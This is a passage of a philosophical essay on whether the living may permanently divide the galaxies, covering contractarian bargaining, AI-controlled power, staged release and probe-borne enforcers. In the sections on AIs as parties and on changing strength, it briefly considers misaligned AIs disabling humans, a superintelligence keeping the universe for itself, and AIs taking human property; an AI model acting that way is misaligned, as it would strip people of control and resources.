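The objection can also be based on freedom. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) describe the republican view that one party dominates another if it has uncontrolled power to interfere with the other, even if it never uses that power. Some republicans conclude that earlier generations dominate later ones. On this view, the owner of a galaxy dominates its tenants even if the owner is kind, so generosity would not remove the objection.

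However, if any power to affect later people amounts to domination, every generation has dominated those after it. Beckman (2016) takes a narrower view in *Power and future people's freedom*, arguing that greenhouse gas emissions do not dominate future people because being hurt by something is different from being subject to someone's power. By this test, people who burned up stars in a race would harm later beings without dominating them, but people who decided which stars later beings could use, and sent machines to stop them from using others, would find it much harder to deny dominating them.

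Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, argues that we leave rules to our successors but do not rule them, since they can always change the rules or stop enforcing them. He compares generations with countries. A state can punish its citizens for what they do abroad when they come home, or seize a house they left behind. A generation can't do the same to its successors, because nobody can travel through time to enforce a law after its makers have died.

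Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) reply that the dead can rule through intermediaries. People are subject to lawmakers who died before they were born if those lawmakers meant to guide later behaviour, and if later officials treat the inherited law as a reason for action and have the power to enforce it. The officials could all refuse at once, but the lawmakers keep some power as long as the officials go along with the law.

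Nightwatchmen would undermine Gosseries's argument more directly. He relies on enforcers dying with their generation, or soon after, and on their replacements being able to make up their own minds. But a machine that outlasted its makers and could not change its instructions would continue the enforcement, as would owners who lived long enough to do it themselves. The division of the galaxies could therefore be a clearer case of ruling the future than any constitution has been.

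### Who should have a say?

Many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it, or at least a representative. The narrower all-subjected principle includes only people whom the decision binds or coerces. Schmidt and Barrett explain that both are hard to apply to future people. The non-identity problem makes it hard to say that a decision affects people who would otherwise never have existed, and later people may not be subject to us if they can repeal our laws. The difficulty about repeal mostly disappears if they cannot undo the division of cosmic resources.

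The all-affected principle would make the living a very small part of the electorate. Schmidt and Barrett cite estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the expected number of future people is at least 10¹⁸ if we allow for settling the stars or digital minds. The eight billion people now alive would be about one in 125 million of those affected. Such estimates are extremely uncertain, but the living would be a small minority on any estimate with enough future people to make the galaxies worth dividing.

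People who do not yet exist cannot vote, so a trustee would have to speak for them. Hobbes would say that an unauthorised trustee cannot make agreements on their behalf, but Beckman (2025) argues in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* that representatives can sometimes be democratically legitimate without authorisation. This might justify giving later beings a spokesperson in the negotiations, but letting the spokesperson sign away those beings' land for ever is a much larger step.

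Later beings could also lose the argument about legitimacy and still have a strong complaint about their shares. Gosseries gives the example of a country that decides to build a nuclear power plant. Perhaps its neighbours have no right to take part in the decision, but the country may still owe them a great deal.

### Governments, companies and a vote of everyone alive

Schmidt and Barrett ask whether longtermist institutions, which give significant weight to the distant future, are legitimate. On common theories, a state has the right to rule only if the governed consent, if its decisions come from a fair democratic procedure, or if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Most living citizens have never consented to longtermist priorities or voted for them. An authority that reserved half of the galaxies for later beings against the wishes of the living would therefore need to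 show that it had the right to rule the living. Schmidt and Barrett also report an opposing argument by Tyler John. If a state has to justify itself to its citizens because it coerces or dominates them, and it stands in the same relation to future people, it has to justify itself to future people too.

A treaty between governments would rest on whatever authority their citizens had given them. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people, so a treaty between them would lack authority over most living people even if both populations supported it. Paine's objection would remain even if every government signed, because citizens cannot delegate a power over posterity that they do not have.

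AI companies have a weaker case, since their shareholders never had authority over the public. A company that claimed galaxies because its probes could get there first would rely entirely on what Paine called assumption.

A vote of everyone alive would answer most complaints from present people who are old enough to vote. It might also treat later people better, since groups that voted in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues left the resource intact for their successors. But Jefferson denied that "even the whole nation itself assembled" could bind its successors beyond its own time, and his reasoning applies equally to the whole species. Even a unanimous vote would not answer this objection, because those successors could not take part in it.

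### Someone must decide

A defender of the division can reply that somebody has to decide and only the living are available. If they refuse, there may be a race that wastes much of what later beings would have wanted. Otsuka makes a similar concession. According to the review of *Libertarianism without Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he wants a governing body to oversee all his voluntary societies, and justifies it on the grounds that there would be disorder without one. The reviewer considers this a substantial retreat from consent.

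Necessity can create authority, but only as much as the emergency requires. A guardian may choose a child's school because someone must, but that doesn't give the guardian authority to choose the child's career at forty. To prevent a race, people alive today need an agreement not to seize galaxies and some way of enforcing it. They don't need to assign permanent owners, and by Ord's estimate they would lose very little by waiting.

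Delay would not produce anyone with better authority, however, because people a million years from now will also have successors and will have no more right to bind them than we do. If the objection is sound, nobody can ever give away a galaxy permanently, though each generation may use what it can reach. That would greatly restrict property rights, and some critics would settle for a division that later beings could reverse.

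### Whether benefits confer authority

Another reply is that later beings will gain from the division. Secure titles might encourage investment, and newcomers would inherit a peaceful universe full of useful knowledge. Madison's accounting partly supports this reply, because it lets people impose obligations on successors who receive at least as much in return. But later beings could receive the peace and the knowledge without losing every star, so the benefits do not explain why that loss should come with them.

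Schmidt and Barrett add that most theorists do not think a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. If Ben manages Cara's farm without asking and doubles the harvest, she may be grateful, but she can still tell him to leave. Theories such as Allen Buchanan's are an exception, because they count a state as legitimate when it meets minimal standards of justice. Someone who accepts such a theory will think a fair enough division needs no further authorisation, so for them the complaint about authority is largely the same as the complaint about shares.

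### Authority as the product of agreement

Mutual-advantage contractarians have a more basic reply, which is that authority comes from agreement among those able to make one. Later beings have grounds to complain that nobody consulted them only if they had a claim to be consulted, and according to the exclusion argument they have no claims of justice.

This reply assumes the point in dispute, since nobody who rejects premise 1 will accept its account of authority. The objector also assumes something a contractarian denies, that people are entitled to a say regardless of their power. But the contractarian still has to answer the complaint, because an agreement between Ann and Ben gives each of them duties to the other and gives Cara none. If duties come only from agreements, Cara arrives in the valley with no duty to stay off the land. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression* similarly argues,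 against the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara's theory of sovereignty across generations, that the living can commit themselves to future people but cannot bind them to reciprocate.

Cara might bind herself by making an agreement of her own. A commenter on Bertram's post describes the social contract as a standing offer, which people accept by obeying the law and respecting property, and may reject at any time at the risk of war. The commenter compares it to a treaty, which we treat as a real agreement even though each side has an army. Cara would have reason to accept such an offer if fighting would leave her worse off than paying rent. The titles would then bind her because she had agreed to respect them, and she could ask for better terms whenever she became strong enough to refuse the old ones.

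Guards could make sure she never did. Gauthier would not count terms people accept only because of coercion, so a contractarian would have to say whether the guards coerce Cara or merely protect the owners' property. That depends on whether the owners' claim to the land was already binding on her, and an agreement she had no part in cannot settle that.

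## Everyone alive, or only those who control advanced AI

Until now Ann and Ben have jointly commanded any guards that protect their land. If Ann alone commanded them, Ben, like Cara, could not refuse her terms. Under premise 2 of the exclusion argument, a being is a party only if it can improve or worsen the prospects of the others. Defenders of the division use this premise to exclude beings who do not exist yet, but it also applies to living people who are powerless.

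Most people today meet the condition easily. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a large enough crowd can bring down a regime. AI that did nearly all human work would remove most people's power to help, and AI police and soldiers might remove their power to resist. Most people would then be in Cara's position, unable to add to the 100 units or to destroy any of them. Anyone who relies on premise 2 to exclude later beings would have to exclude these people too.

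### A bargain with the controller

Suppose one party, which might be a person, a company or a government, controls the most advanced AI. Everyone else bargains with it as a single bloc, and together the two sides can secure 100 units. Without an agreement the bloc gets nothing, so the result depends on what the controller could secure alone.

| Controller alone | Cooperative surplus | Controller ends with | Bloc ends with |
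|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the sides split the surplus equally, as minimax relative concession requires here. The last row has no surplus, so the bloc has nothing to claim.

The difference between the last two rows is large in absolute terms. Five per cent of 20 billion galaxies is a billion galaxies, or an eighth of a galaxy for each of the eight billion people now alive. Even on the lowest of Ord's estimates, that is more than six billion stars per person. People who could still contribute a little might therefore become enormously rich, while those who could contribute nothing would depend on charity.

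However, the table assumes that everyone else acts together. If any one of ten groups could supply the help the controller needs, the controller could hire the one that asked for least, and the groups would bid their share down towards zero.

### Worse than what?

The controller might produce its 90 units with its own machines on land nobody else uses, or it might get some of them by seizing the bloc's farms. Suppose the controller would have produced 50 units and the bloc 40 if they had never met, but the controller will take everything if they meet and fail to agree. Cooperation would raise the total to 100 in either case.

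| Baseline | Disagreement point (controller, bloc) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides never met | 50, 40 | 55, 45 |
| They met and did not agree | 90, 0 | 95, 5 |

Cooperation adds only 10 units, so the division depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. Gauthier's proviso leads to the first row, because it rules out gains that the controller makes by worsening the bloc's situation. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, defends the second. Both philosophers think it irrational to comply with a distribution that leaves one worse off, but Gauthier means worse off than if one had never met the other side, while Viminitz means worse off than if the two sides failed to reach an agreement. Viminitz adds that the difference is often "a matter of life and death".

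Viminitz describes the bloc's actual choice better. If the controller is about to seize the farms, an offer of five units is worth accepting, even though the bloc would have had 40 if the controller had lived on another planet. But Gauthier wanted a bargain whose results people could regard as both fair and prudent. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's view that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Lehning explains that Gauthier's agreement is therefore based on rights and does not create them. Rights that exist before any bargain protect the bloc, but they also weaken the exclusion argument, because its defenders can no longer dismiss later beings' claims merely by pointing out that no bargain created them.

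Gauthier thinks people have reason to respect the proviso only so far as they expect to gain from cooperating with others. But the controller, like the Purple People, would do better by taking what it wanted. It gets 55 units by respecting the proviso and 90 by seizing the farms and making no deal.

Even a controller that respected the proviso could take the galaxies, since merely claiming an unowned galaxy does not violate it. The proviso would therefore protect people's farms without giving them any share of the galaxies. But the controller would violate the proviso if it stopped others from reaching a galaxy they were able to reach, because it would then gain by making them worse off.

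### Subjection by contract

The economist James Buchanan accepted the harsher baseline. In the chapter *Constitutional Contract* of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people on an island with no law. Each divides his effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from the other, until neither can do better by changing his own behaviour. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. He does not assume the two are equals, and he thinks neither has any rights yet. Their first contract is an agreement to disarm, which frees effort for production.

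If one person is strong enough to kill another, Buchanan writes, the agreement between them may be "something similar to the slave contract". The weaker person works for the stronger in return for keeping a little more than bare subsistence. Both gain because they spend less effort on attack and defence.

Gauthier objected that slaves would walk away if their masters took off the chains and dismissed the guards. *Exchanges with and without the sword* (Meadowcroft, 2023) recounts Buchanan's 1988 reply that we can call someone coerced only by comparison with a feasible alternative. A slave who could not survive independently has no such alternative, even if the master's own presence rules it out. This reply lets the stronger side create the conditions that excuse it. A controller of advanced AI that had first taken every farm could point out that nobody else could live without its help.

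Meadowcroft stresses that Buchanan was trying to explain how institutions could arise from agreement, and did not think this justified them. The political theorist Carole Pateman still considered the result embarrassing for contract theory, because it showed a contract between unequals formalising the rule of the strong. A defender of the division can use Buchanan's account to predict that powerless people would accept bad terms, but needs another argument to show that the terms are just.

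Buchanan also wanted reforms to have the consent of everyone whose rights they would change. Meadowcroft and others conclude that slaveowners could then have vetoed abolition. Britain in effect bought their consent in 1833 by compensating them. On the same principle, later beings who wanted land would have to compensate the owners of the galaxies, although nearly everything they could pay with would come from those owners. Meadowcroft's remedy is a right to leave any arrangement one finds intolerable. If everything in the universe already had an owner, people could use this right only to move from one owner to another, so it would be worth much more if some galaxies remained unclaimed.

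In one respect, people facing a controller with perfect machines would be in a weaker position than Buchanan's slaves. A master wants the slave's work and so has a reason to keep the slave alive and fairly healthy. In the last row of the first table, the bloc has no work to offer.

### Who might become the controller

The second and third rows of that table may never apply, since power could remain spread among many people. But rocket launches are already highly concentrated. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit in every year since 2023, according to its prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that's not a problem* (2026). In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of launch capacity once its Starship rocket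 is flying.

Whoever controls launches could also gain control of computing power. In another Forethought episode, Parrack explains that data centres in orbit would become attractive only if Starship brought launch costs down to about $100 a kilogram or less. AI companies that wanted to use them might then depend on whoever owned the rockets.

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, distinguish two ways of using such a lead. In a soft lock-out, the leader captures scarce assets that have no substitute, such as the best orbits or sites on the Moon, which makes it more expensive for rivals to follow. In a hard lock-out, the leader keeps rivals out of space by force, for instance by destroying their rockets with interceptors. A hard lock-out would violate Gauthier's proviso, because the leader would be stopping people who could otherwise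 have got there. It is less clear whether a soft lock-out would violate it, since some of those assets would be useful to the leader even if it had no rivals.

A leader with 99% of launch capacity would have less than 99% of the bargaining power, because rivals might fight back. Forethought lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as possible methods. Suppose the leader could secure 90 of 100 units if nobody interfered, but a rival with no rockets could destroy 40 of them. The disagreement point would then be 50 units for the leader and none for the rival, and the rival would end up with 25 of the 100 units. Parrack also expects the United States to refrain from using space dominance to break nuclear deterrence, even if it builds the capability.

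China, the main rival, is also getting stronger. USCC's *The Final Frontier* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the Chinese government's effort to become the leading space power and finds that it is closing the gap. Abramson, Blanc and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Spot Indicators for Space*, likewise find that the American military advantage in space has been eroding. Both findings are compatible with Forethought's projection, since China could build better satellites and weapons while launching far less mass. Forethought thinks the balance of strength between the two countries could shape a grand bargain between them, even without a space race.

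Such a bargain could exclude everyone else. If the United States and China could each block the other, and nobody else could help or harm either of them, they would split the 100 units between themselves. Rivalry between states protects ordinary people only if those people have some power over a state or if one of the rivals needs their help.

### Votes and the ownership of capital

In democracies, people have power over the state through their votes, but votes matter only while officials would lose something by ignoring them. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) examine what might replace workers' leverage after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to include robots that can do physical work. They describe a common argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers.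 Education and city life also made it easier for workers to organise and strike. If workers lost that leverage, a government might keep paying its citizens for a while, but they would have little way to respond if it stopped.

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control each would give people over machines and other capital.

| Proposal | What people would control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing; owners choose to give |
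| Universal basic income | Their votes for the officials who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, with the state also acting as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, including dividends and perhaps voting rights |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines that they could shut down or even destroy |

The last proposal would restore the power that premise 2 requires by letting people switch off capital, much as workers withhold their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed system would be extremely dangerous. They include it mainly to illustrate how far control could go. By Hobbes's logic, though, a controller who feared the switches would have a reason to disable them first, or to build machines without them.

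Trammell and Ho also think the gloomy argument may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already make large payments to disabled, destitute and elderly people whose work has little market value. Taxpayers support a legal system that forces each of them to pay, and anyone who stopped supporting it would face punishment too. This resembles Vanderschraaf's convention for protecting people who can never return a favour, and it shows that transfers can last without the recipients' labour. But it is weaker evidence about a world with an AI controller, because elderly people can vote, many have children who pay taxes, and most taxpayers expect to grow old. Trammell and Ho concede that a shock, or a renegotiation among the wealthy, could end a system that rested on philanthropy, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on such a system.

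### AIs as parties

The controller might not be human. Goldstein and Salib, who defended private property in space, have also argued for giving AIs some legal rights. They use game-theoretic models to argue that people and misaligned AIs (those that pursue goals people do not want) would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other.

Goldstein and Salib think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the rights people grant to some animals, would have little effect. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. AIs and people could then start with small trades that benefited both, and over time each side would have more to lose by attacking the other. The argument is based on human safety and does not assume that AIs have any welfare to protect, so it is close to mutual-advantage contractarianism.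 It gives AIs more than the gentle usage that Hume thought we would owe to a weaker species.

Goldstein and Salib argue that AIs could have reason to trade with people even after they can do everything better, because trade depends on comparative advantage, or who gives up least by doing a task. For example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might have a limited number of chips. Any chip it used to steer a repair robot would be unavailable for the search. It might therefore offer people something in return for maintaining its servers, perhaps a vaccine that it could design with almost no effort.

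Critics of this reply point out that the supply of AI workers is not fixed. If someone can build another chip and run a specialised AI on it for less than a person needs to live on, the AI has no reason to hire the person. Salib accepts that trade may eventually stop benefiting both sides, but expects this to take longer than most people assume. If he is right, people would have more time to reach an agreement, but the agreement might still not survive once the AIs no longer needed them.

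A contractarian could hardly refuse to bargain with such AIs, since they would satisfy premise 2 better than most humans would. An AI built a week before the division might obtain a large share, while an identical AI built a week later would get nothing. The exclusion argument starts from the difference between beings who exist and beings who do not, but among those who exist, it implies that the strongest get the most, and some of the newest beings may be among the strongest.

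### When relative strength changes

Terms that depend on the parties' relative strength are vulnerable when it changes. James Buchanan discusses this problem in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a later chapter of his book. He observes that heirs may not feel bound by a contract their parents made. They are also less likely to respect existing rights that fall outside their "renegotiation expectations", the range of terms they think they could get from a new bargain. A community can respond by spending more on enforcement or by revising the terms.

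In Buchanan's example, A would have 10 units under anarchy and B would have 2. By disarming, they gain 5 units each, which leaves A with 15 and B with 7. Years later, A comes to believe that anarchy would now give them 6 each. B could threaten to go back to fighting, so A may agree to move to 13 and 9. If they instead bargained from 6 each and split the same total equally, they would get 11 each. A would therefore be giving up 2 units to avoid the risk of losing 4 or more.

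In a larger society, A depends on a government to enforce its claims, and officials may become less willing to do so as the old terms stop matching people's actual strength. Buchanan suggests that this is partly why heirs to great fortunes sometimes campaign for redistribution. They may speak of justice, even sincerely, while giving up part of their position to protect the rest. He thinks heirs are especially vulnerable because inherited land and machines, unlike skills, do not make their owner any stronger in a fight. Someone whose fortune consisted of unvisited galaxies would be even more vulnerable, unless AI enforced the titles permanently.

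Most people now alive might be the first to suffer from a change in bargaining strength. They could make a deal today, while those who control advanced AI still need workers, customers and public support, and a fifty-fifty split would be rational for both sides. But if those in control later became able to secure 90 units on their own, they would have the same reason B had to reopen the terms. If Parfit's criticism of Gauthier is correct, self-interest would give them no reason to keep to the original deal.

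Human owners as a group face the same risk from AIs. *On owning galaxies* expresses doubt that a superintelligent AI would hand the universe over to human owners when it could keep everything for itself. Giving AIs legal property rights might not remove this risk. AIs that could invest better than people might come to own nearly everything. They could then respect one another's property while taking what was left of ours, as dominant groups have often done to weaker ones.

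Property rights might nonetheless survive if AIs followed the instructions of companies and governments whose leaders wanted to keep the present system. Those leaders are often rich, and a rapid transition would leave little time to design a replacement. But leaders who controlled the AIs would not need to honour other people's shares. New elites have displaced old ones during earlier technological changes, as when industrialists displaced landed aristocrats. The informal estimate of galaxy prices allowed for a similar risk.

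### A claim or only a threat

Later beings might gain from this instability, as Cara would if she grew up strong enough to damage the crops. But on the harsher baseline, they would have no claim until they were strong enough to press one, and owners who left them nothing would be imprudent at worst. Later beings who never became strong would get nothing from a new bargain either.

Under Gauthier's proviso, no one gains bargaining power by making threats. Later beings could not use their greater numbers to extract better terms from an owner with sound title to the galaxies. They could still challenge that title, particularly if the owner had kept other people away by force. Their complaint would then depend on how the owner had acquired the galaxies, not on how much damage they could do.

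Neither baseline leads to the division that seemed to follow from the exclusion argument, in which each living person gets two and a half galaxies and later beings get none. If threats count, the controller takes nearly everything until someone stronger appears. If threats don't count, unclaimed galaxies go to whoever can reach them first, which would probably be the controller again.

A defender who wants equal shares for the living could appeal to present uncertainty. If ten companies and governments each had a one-in-ten chance of gaining complete control, they might all prefer a secure tenth to the gamble. They would have reason to include everyone else while they still needed other people's work, votes or acquiescence, but self-interest would not lead them to offer equal shares to people with so little power. The defender could say that every living person should count equally, whatever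 their power. But that is a contractualist argument, and it would be hard to explain why it excludes people born the day after the division.

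## Influencing the future and taking it irrevocably

Anyone who wants to exclude people born the day after the division needs a reason that does not depend on bargaining power. One candidate is that nobody can avoid shaping the future. Where Ann and Ben dig their well will decide where Cara lives, and if they dig no well, she will grow up in a dry valley. Either way, she will inherit conditions she did not choose. Since no one can have a duty to do the impossible, this view holds that people have no duty to leave later beings unbound, and that dividing the galaxies is only a large example of what every generation does.

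### Waiting takes something too

Waiting to divide space would also bind later beings. About three galaxies move out of reach each year and nobody will ever recover them, whereas an owner can still sell, give away or lose a galaxy. A government that leaves space undivided for the sake of later beings therefore gives up some of what it is saving for them.

Ord estimates that a delay of 10 million years would put about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. One year's delay would lose only one part in five billion, so Ord thinks it would be worthwhile if it brought an equally small improvement in the speed of the ships, the chance of surviving to launch them or the quality of what people achieved on arrival. Speed matters most, because ships that were 1% faster could reach about 3% more galaxies, which is roughly what people would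 lose by waiting 150 million years.

The defence also shows at most that unavoidable influence is permissible, which is less than its supporters need. Ann and Ben must put the well somewhere, but they do not have to assign every acre for ever, so doing that still needs a justification. However, opponents of the division have to explain what makes a permanent title different from a well.

### What distinguishes taking from influencing

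They could point to four features of an act: whether later beings can undo it, whether it excludes them from using something, how much it leaves them, and whether the person could have achieved the same aim with less.

| | Can later beings undo it? | Does it exclude them? | What does it leave? | Would less have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding a city | Slowly and at great cost | No, they can live there | Almost all other land | Hardly, since a city has to stand somewhere |
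| Writing a constitution | Yes, if they can amend it | Only from some decisions | All material resources | Often, for instance with an expiry date |
| Burning a forest | Not for centuries | From the forest, but not the land | Depends on how many forests remain | Depends on the reason for the fire |
| Taking permanent title to a galaxy | Only if they can outvote or defeat its guards | Yes | Billions of galaxies after one title, none after all of them | Usually, since a long lease would do |

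Using reversibility alone as the test gives odd results. Nobody can quickly restore a forest that took a thousand years to grow, but a legislature could quickly cancel every title to a galaxy and leave its stars intact. A title becomes irrevocable only when someone can enforce it against everybody who might want to cancel it. The same applies to constitutions. Jefferson wanted them to lapse after nineteen years, but one that people can easily amend binds them very little even if it never lapses.

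Exclusion comes closer to explaining why the title looks like taking, because the title deprives everyone except its owner, whereas a forest fire also deprives the person who lit it. But a locked front door excludes people too, and few would call it a wrong against posterity, because the lock lasts no longer than the house and other people have room to build elsewhere.

How much is left for later beings depends on what all owners take together. An owner who takes one galaxy in 20 billion takes very little, but if every galaxy is claimed this way, later beings may have nothing left. It therefore makes more sense to judge the division of galaxies as a whole than to judge each title separately.

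The last column of the table separates what people want from the means they choose. Someone who hopes to live in a galaxy for a billion years needs secure use of it for that long, and a lease would give her that. A lease would not satisfy someone who wants a galaxy to stay wild for ever. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, lists how many star systems to leave as nature reserves among the hard questions of space governance. But later beings could renew a temporary reserve if they valued wilderness, so someone who insists on a permanent one wants to overrule them if they don't.

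An act is irrevocable appropriation if it both excludes later beings from something and leaves them no way to end the exclusion. How much is left for them affects how serious the act is, and the availability of gentler means affects whether anyone can justify it. By this standard, founding a city and burning a forest are both influence, though burning the forest may still be very wrong. A property title becomes irrevocable appropriation when those who guard it can defeat any later challenge.

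Even if later beings start with no claims, as a mutual-advantage contractarian may hold, the distinction between influencing the future and taking it irrevocably matters under Gauthier's proviso. The proviso permits the original claim to a galaxy but forbids gaining by keeping others out. An owner has reason to pay for guards only if others could come, and by the time the guards act, those newcomers exist and are worse off than if the galaxy had stayed open.

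### Delay and expiry dates

If permanence is the problem, people could agree to temporary arrangements. MacAskill recommends delaying large-scale use of space and making new institutions explicitly temporary. Governments could ban claims outright, require approval from many countries or encourage a norm against them. Restrictions could also take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there, and he thinks the clause might meet little resistance.

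Temporary laws would lapse unless people renewed them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. A limit based on computation would suit a society of digital minds, for whom 20 years might contain many lifetimes of thought. MacAskill cites as a precedent Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations over definitive terms opened five years later, and the new terms came into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

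Contractarians can easily explain why later beings would benefit if titles to galaxies expired and had to be renewed. A country that expects to grow stronger will accept modest terms now if it can reopen them later. Later beings are the extreme case of such a party, and they would benefit in the same way if they took part in the renewal. But the result also depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. If galaxies return to common ownership when a title lapses, the owner has to persuade the newcomers to renew it. But an owner who stays in possession until everyone agrees on something new can keep the galaxies by refusing to agree.

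MacAskill thinks the world will probably not delay widespread settlement, and that whoever seizes resources first is reasonably likely to keep them indefinitely. Officials may have only a few years between realising that settlement is coming and its arrival. An agreement to wait would therefore have to be simple enough to adopt quickly, or already exist in some form.

### Releasing the galaxies in stages

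A compromise would give present people some resources now and leave the rest to be allocated later. The AI Futures Project, which calls *AI 2040* "the least bad plan we currently know of", published a supplement on space that tentatively suggests such a schedule: 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. Each 10% could be a tenth of the original total or of whatever remains. The table assumes that each later date is ten times as far away as the one before, and ignores galaxies lost to the expansion of space.

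| Round | Date | Still open if each round takes a tenth of the whole | Still open if each round takes a tenth of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | In 100 years | 80% | 81% |
| 3 | In 1,000 years | 70% | 73% |
| 7 | In 10 million years | 30% | 48% |
| 10 | In 10 billion years | 0% | 35% |

If each round takes a tenth of the whole, nothing is left after the tenth round, and anyone who arrives later is in the same position as someone born after a single division. If each round takes a tenth of the remainder, the share left after *n* rounds is 0.9ⁿ, which never reaches zero. But each round releases less than the one before, and the seventh would release only 5.3% of the original total, probably to a much larger population.

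On either reading, physics would reduce the resources available in the last rounds. After 10 billion years, about 80% of the galaxies would be out of reach of ships leaving from here, so less than the 35% in the last column would still be available to people in our part of the universe. The loss would be negligible until the seventh round.

Even the first round, which divides a tenth of the 20 billion galaxies among eight billion living people, would give each person a quarter of a galaxy, or at least 12 billion stars on Ord's lowest estimate. It is hard to name a personal project that would be possible with 125 billion stars but not with 12 billion, except owning as much as possible. Present people could therefore achieve most of what they want from the division with a tenth of the galaxies.

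A critic of *AI 2040* would divide space by distance instead. People today would allocate everything within 1,000 light years, a small part of the Milky Way, and leave each further shell of the same thickness to a future competition or civic process. Later rounds would tend to be larger, because shells farther out have more volume. The second has seven times the volume of the first, and the tenth has 271 times as much.

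About 16.5 million such shells lie between here and the edge of the reachable region, so the interval between openings would matter a great deal. If a new shell opened every thousand years, permission to settle would spread outwards at the speed of light and no ship would ever have to wait. If one opened only every 10,000 years, most galaxies would move out of reach before their turn came. Present people would have to choose the interval, and the share of resources lost could range from almost none to nearly all depending on their choice.

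Supporters of staged release point out that it lets people correct mistakes between rounds, but it also gives people time to prepare for the next round. If each round divides resources equally per person, people might copy themselves to collect more. The critic would count all of a person's copies as one person, and would adjust later rounds for people who had used earlier shares to enhance their abilities. Those who received the first tenth might also use it to dominate the process that allocates the second. The reserve would then protect later beings only if someone could keep the first owners from taking it.

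### The costs of leaving space open

By Ord's figures, waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of the galaxies. Nobody knows how much a race for unallocated galaxies would waste, but if it would waste more than 1%, people would do better to wait 50 million years than to race. This favours an enforced delay over a free-for-all. Merely declining to assign titles would not be enough, because everyone would still be free to race, and a delay that ended with a division by strength would only give the rivals longer to arm.

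Goldstein and Salib worry about what it would take to enforce the "long reflection", Ord and MacAskill's proposal that humanity should reach safety and then work out what a good future would be, perhaps over centuries, before doing anything irreversible. At 3% annual growth, the world economy would be about 360 times larger in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib argue that people could spend 200 years preparing for such change only if they first blocked it, and they ask whether blocking it would require bans on space settlement and AI development.

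The objection is serious for a ban on leaving the solar system. Ord puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts and the sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing at 3% a year, power use would take about 1,050 years to reach the sun's output. If it doubled every year, it would take about 45. Astral Codex Ten describes growth in *AI 2040* as reaching triple digits, which means at least doubling annually. At that rate, such a ban could begin to hurt within a lifetime.

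A ban on permanent titles to other galaxies would burden present people much less. Even at almost the speed of light, a round trip to the nearest large galaxy would take about five million years, so no title to it could relieve a shortage here in the meantime. People could also settle the Milky Way under leases while leaving everything beyond it open.

One of Goldstein and Salib's own arguments for democracy supports this. Voters do not have to identify the best policy in advance, because they can notice that things are going badly and remove the government responsible. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct mistakes may become more valuable in the far future, when people will be less certain which policies are right and bad ones may be easier to entrench. If no electorate could ever revise a title to cosmic resources, voters could not correct the largest decision. Goldstein and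 Salib could reply that a democracy may tax owners or break up their holdings, but then the titles are not permanent in the relevant sense.

The greatest risk of waiting may be political. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if the United States and China agreed to slow AI down and then did nothing for fifty years, the agreement would probably collapse. The START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades between them, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* therefore aims to get what it needs from the agreement within a decade or two. By contrast, seven rounds of staged release would take 10 million years. Alexander expects the danger of going slowly to shrink once trustworthy AIs control the most dangerous weapons, which suggests that a long moratorium on claiming galaxies would also need AI to enforce it.

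### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought would put nightwatchmen on every probe to protect property and to stop colonies from creating astronomical suffering or destroying the universe. A colony might be able to set off vacuum decay, which would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light, though this danger may not be real. Punishing the colony afterwards could not help, so the nightwatchmen would have to be in place beforehand. Forethought therefore accepts that people might have to delay the first probes until they had carefully chosen the rules.

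Forethought nonetheless calls the proposal "a lock-in event", because bad rules could last as long as the machines. If the rules covered too much and were too hard to change, they could end moral and social progress. If they covered too little or were too easy to change, rogue colonies would find gaps in them or rewrite them. The supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that even a superintelligent AI might need to reflect before it could define torture or slavery precisely, so an early code would probably contain mistakes.

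A fault in the machines could be as bad as a fault in the rules. If every nightwatchman had the same design, a single bug could endanger every colony. Varied designs would avoid this, but each additional design would raise the chance that at least one was flawed, and one rogue colony might be enough for a disaster. The nightwatchmen might also have to watch every large industrial site around every settled star.

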